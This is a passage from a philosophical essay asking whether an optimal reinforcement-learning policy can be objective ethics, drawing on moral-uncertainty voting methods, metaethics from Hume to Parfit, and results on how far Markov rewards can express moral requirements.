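Someone who finds several of these rewards plausible could give each some credence, meaning a degree of belief, and try to act well by all of them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned this idea into learning algorithms and tested them on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. Their agents moved around a small grid and were unsure between two theories. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes, and counts it more heavily if the agent pushes somebody onto the track. In one version, *X* people are in the trolley's way and the agent has three options:

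| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by our credence in it and add up the results. With five people on the track and a credence of ½ in each theory, diverting the trolley comes out best, at −1.5 against −2.5 for both alternatives. But if every deontological score is ten times as large, doing nothing is best, and if every score is a tenth as large, pushing the man is best. Neither change affects how the deontological theory ranks the options, or even how it ranks gambles. As with Ann and Ben, the answer depends on a common scale that neither theory provides.

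Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of how large its numbers are. The first method, Nash voting, gave each theory the same budget of votes and trained a separate learner to cast them according to that theory. The agent weighted the votes by credence and took the action with the highest total. In a simpler trolley problem, with one person on the side track, the theory with the higher credence always prevailed, whether doing nothing would harm two people or many. This happened because each learner did best by casting all its votes for the option its theory ranked highest. When the agent faced two such problems in a row with a single budget, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second, so the stakes began to affect the result. With the three options in the table, the agent almost never diverted the trolley,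 although this is the natural compromise.

Their second method, variance voting, prevents such tactics by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores:

$$\text{votes for } a = C_1\,\frac{Q_1(a) - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + C_2\,\frac{Q_2(a) - \mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

The agent takes the action with the most votes. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two theories, *C* is the credence in a theory, and *Q* is the expected total under that theory from taking action *a* now and following the agent's policy afterwards. Subtracting μ, the average over the available actions, and dividing by σ, their typical spread, puts the theories on a comparable scale. With this method, the agent's choice depended on the stakes, and it diverted the trolley when the two credences were similar.

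It also has a serious flaw, which is that adding an option neither theory would ever recommend can change the agent's decision. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the simpler problem, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The agent then often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, has equal credence in both theories, and is equally likely to face any number of people from one to ten. Without the doomsday option, the formula favours diverting the trolley if seven or more people are in danger. Adding that option raises the utilitarian spread from about 2.7 to 140, but the deontological spread only from 0.5 to 4.5. The difference between harming one person and harming ten is then tiny relative to the utilitarian spread, so the agent does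 nothing even when ten people are in danger.

No voting method can avoid every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a method without randomness always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, it must let a single voter decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimity but doesn't ignore the doomsday option. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimity, though they don't prove it. They conclude that the best method may depend on the theories and the situation, so an agent that is unsure about ethics also has to choose a voting method, partly on ethical grounds.

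The experiments used tiny worlds and hand-written scores, so they are better evidence about the methods than about how a moral agent would behave in a realistic setting. Ecoffet and Lehman took the credences as fixed and suggested that a designer's own beliefs or a survey could supply them. They also suggested that a common scale might exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers might infer it by asking people what to do in many dilemmas. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho, writing two years later, don't consider an agent that is unsure of its reward. If the spreads in variance voting settle, such an agent maximises a single weighted sum of the theories' scores, with weights that come from the credences and voting method somebody chose for it.

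## What would it mean for the optimal policy to be objective ethics?

Suppose everyone agreed on the theories, the credences and the voting method, leaving a single reward. An agent with that reward would have an optimal policy, and Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho would say that this policy is the objective ethics for that agent. Both "is" and "objective" can mean several things in this claim, and evidence that supports it on one interpretation may not support it on another.

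### Four readings of "is"

The claim that the optimal policy is objective ethics might simply define "ethical" as "optimal given the reward". Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho sometimes write as if they intended only this, as when they mention the optimal policy for human beings "(which we will call objective ethic)". A definition can report how people already use a word or propose a new use. This one is false as a report, because people can say without contradiction that a murderer chose the best possible plan and acted unethically. If it instead proposes a new use, it needs no evidence, but calling the optimal policy "ethical" does not give it any of morality's authority.

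The sentence might instead state an identity, like "water is H₂O". People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing about hydrogen or oxygen, so "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but they refer to the same substance. "Right" and "optimal" could likewise differ in meaning but refer to the same property. Anyone who claims this has to specify the reward, because every fixed rule of conduct is optimal for some reward. They also have to show that optimality for that reward explains what we already know about rightness, as the structure of H₂O explains why ice floats.

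A weaker claim is that optimality and rightness are different properties that coincide. The standard example in philosophy is that every creature with a heart has kidneys, although having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. If giving honest weight is right even for the impatient shopkeeper, whose optimal policy is to cheat, then optimality and rightness merely coincide for the patient shopkeeper. To find out how far they coincide, we would have to compare them in many cases, including strange ones, and we would need an independent way to tell what is right.

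The optimal policy might instead be only part of a model of ethics, as the Madrid paper suggests by calling its framework a metaphor. A model is useful if it explains or predicts something. For example, the shopkeeper's model predicts that people will cheat more when they expect fewer future dealings with the same customers, and a researcher could check whether they do. But a model can have features that the real thing lacks. An economist may be able to prove that a market settles at stable prices if its traders have perfect foresight, but this doesn't prove that the local fish market does. The existence theorem shows only that the model contains an optimal policy, so the paper goes further than a metaphor can support when it concludes that "an objective ethic exists".

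### Three senses of "objective"

A claim that some policy maximises some reward can be objective in the sense that it is true regardless of opinion. Suppose a man plans to poison his uncle for the inheritance. Small doses over several months would give him a 60% chance of getting the money without being caught, and a single large dose would give him 30%. If nothing else matters to him, the small doses are his better plan. If he believed otherwise, he would be wrong, and a toxicologist could correct him. Kant also used a poisoner as an example in 1785, when he observed that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as means to their ends.

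The claim doesn't make the poisoner's policy optimal for all agents. His uncle's nurse wants the old man to live, so her optimal policy is to throw the poison away. Whether the poisoner's policy binds him also depends on what he wants. If he learns that his uncle is bankrupt, he can drop the plan without failing to do anything required of him.

If a question specifies the reward, the best policy is the same whoever asks, but people can still disagree about whether to follow it. The Madrid paper relies on a specified reward when it says there is "an objective policy that maximizes the possibilities of human survival". The question "Which policy gives the poisoner the best chance of inheriting?" also has an answer that doesn't depend on who asks, and the nurse and the poisoner can agree on it completely while disagreeing about what to do.

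People who hope for an objective ethics often want it to be true regardless of opinion, the same for everyone, and categorical, meaning binding whatever one wants. The existence theorem helps only with the first of these. Even a policy that was optimal for everyone wouldn't be categorical. Like the advice to keep one's options open, it would still depend on what people wanted.

### From "is" to "ought"

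David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The identification claim invites the same switch:

1. This policy gives the highest expected discounted reward.
2. Therefore agents ought to follow it.

The conclusion follows if we add the premise that agents ought to do whatever gives the highest expected discounted reward. That premise is a controversial moral claim if the reward is the survival of humanity, and it is false if the reward is an uncle's money. The theorems about MDPs don't contain the word "ought", so the premise can't be derived from them.

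The logician Arthur Prior found some trick exceptions to Hume's rule. For example, "Tea-drinking is common in England" implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But since the first half is true, we can't conclude anything from this about how to treat New Zealanders.

Naturalists, who think moral facts are natural facts of the kind we could discover by observation, have a better reply. "This glass contains water" doesn't logically entail "This glass contains H₂O" either. The inference needs the premise that water is H₂O, which chemists discovered. Hume's gap is between statements, and two statements on opposite sides of it can still describe the same fact.

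G. E. Moore tried to rule out such identities in 1903 with the open question argument. Someone who understands the words wouldn't ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, but could still ask whether something pleasant is good, so "good" can't just mean "pleasant". Moore thought the same argument worked for every natural property, and concluded that goodness isn't a natural property.

It makes sense to ask, "The small doses are optimal given his reward, but are they right?", and most people would answer no. The question stays open if the reward is the survival of humanity. The government that imprisoned a million innocent people for a slightly better chance of survival was following the optimal policy, but we can still ask whether it acted rightly. This is strong evidence that "right" doesn't mean "optimal", but only weak evidence that being right and being optimal are different things, because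 "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was also an open question in 1700, even though water is H₂O.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton accepts that nobody can prove a definition of "right", so questions like Moore's will always remain open. He thinks some of these open questions are more disturbing than others, and that we should judge a proposed definition by how well it captures what we use the word for when we evaluate conduct, and by how well it contributes to theories that explain things. His model is valence, the capacity of an atom to combine with others. Chemists used valence to explain which compounds form, and they had more reason to believe in it once physicists explained it in terms of atomic structure.

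Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that "right" doesn't work like "water". Imagine a planet just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a different chemical, which its people call "water". If they say "Water isn't H₂O", they don't contradict us, because they are talking about something else. Now suppose their word "right" has come to track the survival of their species, while ours has come to track equal concern for everyone. If they say "It is right to imprison the million" and we say "It isn't", we seem to be disagreeing about what to do. That would be hard to explain if each word simply named the property it tracked. Lane argues in a dissertation that Railton's naturalism can escape both this argument and Moore's, but for reasons that expose it to empirical testing.

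The two cases also differ in practice. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) points out that conclusions about what is good or what we should do ideally lead to action, unlike scientific conclusions. Someone who learns that water is H₂O has nothing further to decide, but someone who learned that "right" names whatever best serves human survival might still wonder whether to do it.

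### Etiquette and the moral "ought"

Many philosophers have thought that moral requirements aren't open to that doubt, because such requirements bind people regardless of what they want. Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), argued that nobody had shown this. She started with a difference in how we use "should". If we tell a traveller he should take a certain train, we take it back when we learn he isn't going where we thought. But if we tell him he should keep a promise, we don't take it back when we learn he has nothing to gain by keeping it.

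But the rules of etiquette work the same way. Somebody who gets an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if they think the rule is silly. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't withdraw this because the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks. Yet nobody concludes that the club's rules have a special authority over all rational beings. So even if the shopkeeper must weigh honestly on her last day of trading, whatever she wants, this doesn't yet set morality apart from etiquette.

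Foot therefore distinguished two senses of "binding". A rule can *apply* to people who don't care about it, as etiquette does, or it can *give them a reason* to obey. Defenders of categorical requirements think that moral rules give everyone a reason, but Foot found no good argument for this. In her view, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and a wicked man may achieve his purposes very efficiently. He "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She suspected that talk of morality's inescapable force reflects feelings left behind by a strict moral upbringing. People can feel bound when nothing binds them, just as they can feel as if they are falling when they aren't moving downwards.

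The theory of optimal policies fits this view of rationality very well, since it gives grounds to criticise agents only for failing to get what their own reward favours. By that standard, the poisoner errs only if he picks the wrong dose. We can judge anyone's conduct by its effect on humanity's chances of survival, whether or not he cares about them, so a defender of the survival policy could say that it applies to everybody. But we can also judge anyone's conduct by the rules of the smoking room, so applying to everybody in this sense doesn't distinguish the survival policy from those rules.

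Foot didn't think this destroyed morality. She thought Kant was wrong to assume that anybody who doesn't act from duty acts for his own pleasure or happiness. A man can want other people to be well for their own sake, which gives him a reason to help them that doesn't depend on his reputation or income. He can be honest because he wants to live openly with his neighbours. During the siege of Leningrad, the city's survival depended on enough citizens happening to be devoted to it, and Foot remarked that this didn't seem to trouble them. She suggested that moral people could see themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

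Foot would say that somebody who doesn't volunteer ought to care about others, but she denied that this "ought" gives him a reason to start. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) examines how far morality, on her early view, depends on the idiosyncrasies of individuals. She later rejected the comparison with etiquette, according to Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021). In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that human beings need virtues as wolves need to hunt in packs, and that acting well is part of being rational. But her 1972 challenge doesn't depend on the comparison being exact. Anyone who says that the optimal policy binds the poisoner still has to explain what reason it gives him to follow it.

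### Accepting relativism

One response is to accept that it gives him none. If ethics is relative to a reward function, the identification claim follows almost directly from the mathematics. This relative view also explains why moral views differ, and it needs no properties that scientists couldn't recognise. It still allows for moral error, because people can be wrong about which policy is optimal for their own reward function.

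A drawback of this view is that the poisoner does nothing wrong by his own standard if he gives the right dose. When the nurse says "Poisoning him is wrong" and the poisoner says "It isn't", each statement is true relative to the speaker's own reward, so it is hard to see what they disagree about. Yet they do seem to disagree about more than their own preferences.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman tried to soften this consequence. He held that what a person morally ought to do depends on what that person has reason to do, given his aims. On his view it sounds odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of six million Jews, if the murders served his ends, but we can still say that Hitler was evil. Railton replies that it is much odder to call somebody consummately evil and deny that he ought to have acted differently. He would rather make moral obligation independent of the agent's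 own reasons, so that it remains whatever the agent wants.

### Rationality from a social point of view

Railton's own theory is the most developed version of the identity reading. He identifies the right action with the one that would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally and the person judging had full and vivid information. Actions can be more or less right, depending on how close they come to this ideal. In MDP terms, rightness is optimality when the reward is everyone's good.

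To show that facts about what ought to be can explain events, he uses the example of a roof that collapsed under snow. Someone might say it fell because the rafters ought to have been two inches deeper. An engineer can restate the "ought" as a conditional: if a roof of that design is to bear that much snow, its rafters must be at least that deep. The statement sets a standard for builders and also explains why the roof fell.

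Railton thinks societies can fail in a similar way. A society that ignores a group's interests builds up a potential for unrest. Repression, or an upbringing that teaches the group to expect nothing better, may keep the unrest from appearing. When the group's members gain resources or see that change is possible, they press for better treatment. According to Railton, this pressure helps explain why moral rules have gradually come to protect more people. It would also explain why rules against aggression are firmer than rules about sharing wealth, since victims of aggression tend to resist.

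This account is incomplete because resistance depends on power as well as interests. Infants and people not yet born can't revolt. A society that responded only to pressure would move towards counting the interests of those who could cause trouble, whereas Railton's standard counts everyone's interests equally. We can also explain a slave revolt by what the slaves wanted and what opportunity they had, without mentioning that slavery was wrong. Railton admits that his history is sketchy and one-sided, and that it is too general to favour his standard over close rivals. The identity is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that water is H2O.

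Railton also accepts that his theory may not give everyone a reason to be moral. Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever he can do so safely. In Railton's version, the knave understands what justice is and agrees that he is unjust, but asks what that has to do with him. Railton thinks the knave may have no reason to change, even though his conduct is wrong. He compares morality with logic, where a man may hold two contradictory beliefs about people he met years ago. If nothing depends on them, he has no reason to spend a week hunting for the contradiction, but his beliefs are still inconsistent. This position is coherent, and it gives the moral "ought" a better basis than etiquette has, because rules about smoking rooms don't take everyone's interests into account. But it doesn't settle Foot's question about the knave's reasons.

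### What agents can't avoid wanting

Christine Korsgaard, a constitutivist, tries to answer that question by examining what it is to be an agent. In her view, a person who acts makes herself into a single agent by choosing according to principles she can endorse, rather than just giving way to her strongest impulse. If she treats her projects as worth pursuing because she has chosen them, she must also value her own capacity to choose. Other people have the same capacity, so Korsgaard argues that the agent must value it in them too, which rules out poisoning them for money.

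If this works, the poisoner has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes Kantian theories of this kind as the most ambitious form of constructivism, because they make moral obligations binding on all rational beings. Constructivism is the view that moral truths come from practical reasoning and not from a separate moral reality.

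One could make a similar argument for optimal policies. If being an agent just means trying to maximise some reward, then every agent is already committed to following its optimal policy, and we no longer need Hume's missing premise. But the nurse and the poisoner both meet this standard, so it has authority over every agent only because it has no moral content. Korsgaard's argument has moral content, but only because it goes from valuing one's own capacity to choose to valuing other people's. The poisoner could reject that step, saying that his choices matter to him because they are *his*.

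Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that even a successful argument of this kind would lack authority. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly makes someone an agent. If we tell the shmagent that his movements don't count as actions, he can ask why he should care. Similarly, if a man moves chess pieces correctly but doesn't try to win, we can tell him that he isn't really playing chess. That gives him a reason to try to win only if he has a reason to play chess.

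Constitutivists often reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess, and that anyone who asks for a reason is already deliberating as an agent. Enoch doesn't think this helps. A conscript who can't leave the army may still have no reason to fight well. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different reply, that being an agent could in principle give us reasons even if we have no reason to be agents. This is plausible, because a woman can have duties to her father without ever having had a reason to be his daughter. The objection is therefore not decisive, but the reply shows only that agency could give us reasons, not that it does or that those reasons would be moral.

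### The coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, who posed the Darwinian dilemma for realists, agrees with Korsgaard that there are no reasons apart from the standpoint of agents who value things. But she doubts that this standpoint has any moral content that all agents must share. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) report her view that a claim about what somebody ought to do is true if it follows from that person's values, which make up their practical point of view. Walden quotes her as saying that an agent's reasons depend on "his or her particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points".

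Of these theories, Street's is the closest to the identification claim as the Madrid paper's abstract states it, with ethical principles depending on an agent's conditions. If a reward function replaces the agent's values, the optimal policy follows from that function and the facts about the world. People can be badly wrong about what follows from their values, so they have something to discover. The comparison is imperfect because people's values conflict and change as they think about them, whereas a reward function is fixed and already assigns a number to everything.

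In their main objection, Street's critics imagine a version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, who values torture above everything else and whose values and beliefs are perfectly consistent. Her theory implies that he ought to torture people. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises three of her replies. First, hardly any human being could be this consistent. Second, the conclusion might seem less strange if we could imagine such a creature in full detail. Third, even if he has a reason to torture people, the rest of us may still have a reason to stop him.

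The first reply is fairly convincing about real tyrants. Most of them also want affection, safety or the respect of posterity, so they may well be acting against some of their own values. The reply is less convincing in an MDP, where the man rewarded for each day of torture is already a coherent Caligula. The last reply is correct, but it concerns what we should do. Many people also want to say that Caligula himself has a reason to stop, but on Street's theory he has none.

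### Principles that everyone could will

Derek Parfit thought Caligula does have such a reason. According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit held that moral statements are objectively true or false, and that things are valuable whether or not we desire them. On this view, the fact that torture would hurt a man is a reason for anyone not to torture him, even someone who enjoys it.

Parfit also gave optimality a central place in ethics. He called principles "optimific" if everyone's accepting them would make things go best, judged impartially. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) claims that Kant's test of universal law succeeds once revised in two ways, but only because the revised test supports rule consequentialism, the theory that we should follow the rules with the best consequences. Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit* quotes the revised test as "Everyone ought to follow the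 principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will".

A simple case shows how the two ideas are supposed to meet. Suppose one principle would save five strangers but lose me my arm, and another would save my arm but let them die. I have strong personal reasons to prefer the second, but five deaths matter so much that I also have sufficient reason to accept the first, so I could rationally will it. The strangers couldn't rationally will the second, because it would sacrifice all their lives for somebody else's arm. The first principle is therefore the only one everyone could rationally will, and it has the better outcome. Parfit argued that this holds generally, and that the best version of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which looks for principles nobody could reasonably reject, supports the same principles. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1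 and 2* explains that Parfit meant this agreement, which he called the Triple Theory, to undermine pessimism about moral progress.

The argument is weakest where the optimific principle requires great sacrifices. If following it would mean that a mother's child dies so that several other children live, it isn't obvious that she could rationally will it. Parfit needs her impartial reasons to be strong enough to make willing it rational in every such case.

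Some critics share Parfit's realism but reject his principles. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory'*, object that on all three theories an act is wrong *because* a principle that passes a certain test forbids it, when the test should at most help us find out what is wrong. This objection seems strong in simple cases. Poisoning an old man is surely wrong because of what it does to him, and the results of everyone accepting a principle about poison don't seem to explain why it is wrong.

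Parfit's theory also can't justify the identification claim by itself. His principles are best by an impartial standard of value, and he thought claims about value are irreducibly normative, so no natural fact could be the same as a fact about value. Because his theory starts from claims about value, it doesn't bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". An engineer turning it into an MDP would have to know what is valuable before writing down the reward. Parfit also often used "best" for several things at once, each no worse than anything else, so principles could tie, as policies can.

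### What each reading gives up

The five theories differ in which kinds of objectivity they offer:

| Theory | True regardless of opinion? | The same for everyone? | Does everyone have a reason to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Once a standard is fixed | No | No |
| Railton's realism | Yes | One standard, but different norms for different societies | No |
| Korsgaard's constitutivism | Yes, given what agency is | Yes | Yes, if the argument works |
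| Street's constructivism | Once a person's values are fixed | No | No |
| Parfit's realism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition works only as a proposal about terminology. Anyone who adopts it can say that objective ethical principles exist, but must also accept that the poisoner has such principles and that having them does not justify what he does.

If the reward is whatever the agent happens to have, the optimal policy is not objective ethics. The poisoner's plan is optimal but wrong, and one such case shows that optimality and rightness are different properties. A relativist can deny that the plan is wrong for the poisoner, but must then give up the claim that the nurse is right and the poisoner is mistaken. The optimal policy could still be objective ethics for a specific reward, such as Railton's. Defenders of that view would need much better evidence that Railton's standard explains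 how moral norms develop, and they would have to concede that a rational knave may have no reason to follow it.

Optimal behavior and moral behavior do overlap, but only partly. If the patient shopkeeper's customers stopped noticing when they were given short weight, cheating them would become optimal. We would naturally conclude that the town needs an inspector of weights, not that cheating had become right.

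The model involves the weakest claims and is the easiest to defend. It lets Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho study how people come to hold their moral views without claiming that those views are true. To reach the stronger conclusion that the survival policy binds everyone, they would need an argument like Korsgaard's or Parfit's. Neither argument relies on the existence theorem or makes human survival the sole measure of what is right.

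## Can moral requirements be written as a reward to maximise?

Korsgaard and Parfit state their principles in words, but the reward function of an MDP is a table of numbers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all our goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If he is right, and our purposes include keeping promises and respecting rights, some reward function should capture them fully.

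### What the reward hypothesis assumes

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when the hypothesis holds. They start from a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries between histories. They prove that some reward function and discount can reproduce such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The discount can depend on what has just happened, and it can equal 1.

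| Axiom | What it requires | A moral reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Some values may not be comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Few moralists reject it |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Fairness may depend on the chances themselves |
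| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Some wrongs may have no price |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same event before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the event and is never negative | Past acts may change what is right now |

The independence axiom conflicts with Diamond's view that tossing a coin to decide who gets the only dose of medicine is fairer than picking a patient. If giving it to either patient is equally good, the axiom implies that the toss is just as good as picking one. A defender can keep the axiom by counting the procedure as part of the outcome. Then "Ben got the medicine after a fair toss" and "Ben got it because the doctor picked him" are different histories, which a ranking may treat differently.

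Continuity seems to let a trivial gain outweigh a small enough risk of murder. If A is finding a penny, B is nothing happening, and C is the murder of an innocent person, there must be some chance of the murder so small that the penny makes up for it. People who drive across town to save a little on groceries accept a tiny chance of killing somebody, and few of us think they act wrongly, so this implication is less outrageous than it sounds. The axiom is more plausible for risks like these than for deliberate murder.

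Temporal indifference causes trouble even for an ordinary debt. If a man borrowed ten pounds from Ann yesterday, paying Ann today is better than paying Ben, and if he borrowed from Ben, the reverse is true. The axiom allows yesterday's event to shrink the difference between the two payments but not to reverse it, so no ranking that satisfies the axiom can get both cases right. The obvious repair is to make the debt part of what he observes today. "Paying Ann while owing her" and "paying Ann while owing Ben" are then different events, and each can have its own reward.

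### Two towns

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which sets of policies a reward can mark out as acceptable. One of their examples has the same structure as the case of a traffic officer who works in an eastern town and a western town on alternate days. She may tell drivers to keep left in both towns or right in both, but different rules would cause crashes among people who drive between them. Her state is the town she is in, and her actions are "left" and "right".

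Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then "left" attains the maximum in the Bellman equation for the eastern town, because "left in both" is optimal, and "right" attains it for the western town, because "right in both" is optimal. Any policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal, as the proof of the existence theorem showed. So "left in the east, right in the west" is as optimal as the two safe policies, even though it causes crashes.

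It doesn't help to ask for less, and require only that the acceptable policies do better than the others. The officer changes towns every day whatever she does, so each policy's value is one amount for what she does in the east plus another for what she does in the west. Writing the eastern rule first,

$$V(\text{left, left}) + V(\text{right, right}) = V(\text{left, right}) + V(\text{right, left})$$

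If both acceptable policies beat both of the others, the left side would be larger than the right.

Such cases don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. The environments were small, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. The share that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A moral code that permits several very different ways of life would probably be among the harder ones to express, although the sets tested were random and not moral codes.

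The state can again include history. If it includes yesterday's instruction, a reward of 1 for repeating that instruction makes the officer consistent, and she can choose either side on her first day. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that automatically adds such history to the state when a reward depends on past states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests treating a task that no reward can express as a sign that the description of the state may leave out too much.

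This is a good reply to the claim that rewards cannot express such requirements. But somebody has to know which facts about the past matter. If the state records debts but not promises, the agent will pay its debts and break its promises, however carefully the designer chose the reward. Recording everything avoids the choice, but then no state ever recurs, so an agent that learns from experience can never try a different action in the same state.

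### People who differ in patience

History also has to go into the state when a reward combines people with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with somebody who wants both to play and to work. A day of play is worth 0.5 to her and a day of work 0.3, but she discounts play at γ = 0.5 and work at γ = 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

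| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

She plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day she faces the same table, so she plays again, and she ends up following the worst of the four plans. A household robot that served impatient Alice and patient Bob by adding up their values would make the same mistake.

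Pitis proves that, given some technical conditions, the preferences of people with different discount factors can't be combined in a way that meets three requirements. The combined preferences must follow the usual axioms for choice under risk, be indifferent whenever everyone is, and rank tomorrow's options today as they will rank them tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of each person's value, with fixed weights. If a choice matters only to Alice, postponing it by a day must therefore shrink its importance by her discount factor, and the same holds for Bob and his. A single Bellman equation has only one discount factor for each state and action, so it can't match both.

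The solution is to let the weights change. Each day the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor and stores the result in the state, which takes one extra number per person. After a day of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working.

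This solution has a troubling result for Alice and Bob. If they start with equal weights and have the same discount factors as play and work, Alice's weight after ten days is less than a three-hundredth of Bob's. On the first day she cared very little about the tenth, but when the tenth day comes she cares about it as much as anybody. Pitis notes that perfect consistency gives the first day's preferences control over all later ones. He suggests letting the influence of old weights fade, which gives up some consistency to be fairer to later decision-makers. His axioms don't settle how quickly it should fade, which is a moral question.

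### Duties as limits

Many people think of duties and rights as limits on how we may pursue our goals, not as further goals. A constrained MDP has this form, with one reward to maximise and one or more other totals, such as expected harm, that must stay within a limit.

Suppose a carrier can take a fast road past a school or a slow road around it. The fast road earns him 10, with 4 chances in 10,000 of hitting a child. The slow road earns 6 and endangers nobody. The law allows a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per trip, so he can't always take the fast road. But if he chooses at random and takes the fast road with a probability of one quarter, his risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 and he earns 7 on average. The best policy within the limit is therefore random, whereas an agent in an ordinary finite, discounted MDP never needs to randomise.

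No fine can replace the limit, because no fine makes the mixture that is best under the limit the only optimum. With a fine of 10,000 for hitting a child, the expected fine on the fast road is 4 and the two roads are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the fast road. With a smaller fine he should always take the fast road, and with a larger one he should always take the slow road.

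Bowling and colleagues point out that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity, and the carrier's goal violates both. He ranks the slow road above the fast one because only the slow one is legal. Yet he violates independence by ranking a one-quarter chance of the fast road, with the slow road otherwise, above the slow road for certain. Continuity would require some lottery between this legal mixture and the fast road to be exactly as good as the slow road. No such lottery exists, because the mixture itself is better than the slow road, and adding any further chance of the fast road makes it illegal and therefore worse than the slow road.

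It isn't clear that this counts against the axioms. A carrier who rolls dice each morning to decide whether to endanger children hardly seems to be respecting their rights. He takes as much risk as the limit on expected harm allows, so the limit permits too much deliberate danger. A limit of zero would stop him from ever taking the fast road, but it would also forbid the slow road if that carried a one-in-a-billion chance of harm, along with nearly everything else people do. This difficulty isn't peculiar to MDPs, since anyone who believes in absolute rights has to say what they imply about small risks.

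Some duties concern what *could* happen. A man who looks after a friend's savings must always be able to return them, even if the friend never asks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal. They prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any given environment, but that no single reward can do so in all environments, except in trivial cases. The designer has to work out by hand which states still allow the money to be returned, and do it again whenever the environment changes.

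### Duties in order of rank

A moralist might instead rank duties in strict order. The agent first fulfils the highest duty as well as possible, and uses the next one only to choose between policies that tie on the first. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

Whether a reward can express this depends on whether it only has to make one particular policy optimal or has to rank *all* policies in the right order. If the policy fixes one action per state, a reward of 1 for obeying it is enough to make it optimal. For the stricter requirement, Skalse and Abate prove that when a ranking depends on the expected totals of several rewards, a single reward can reproduce it only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Lexicographic orderings and constraints don't come from such a sum, except in degenerate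 cases.

Their reason for asking for the full ranking is practical, since learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complicated world. The moral reason is at least as strong, because people often fall short of the best policy and some failures are morally worse than others. A burglar does something terrible if he ties up the householder, but he should still do that rather than kill him.

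A research group around Manel Rodriguez-Soto builds agents with ordered values. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes their procedure, which specifies individual and ethical rewards separately and then converts them into a single reward through an "ethical embedding". In a later experiment, reported in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own objective). The agent learned to behave in line with these values, and its behaviour depended on their order.

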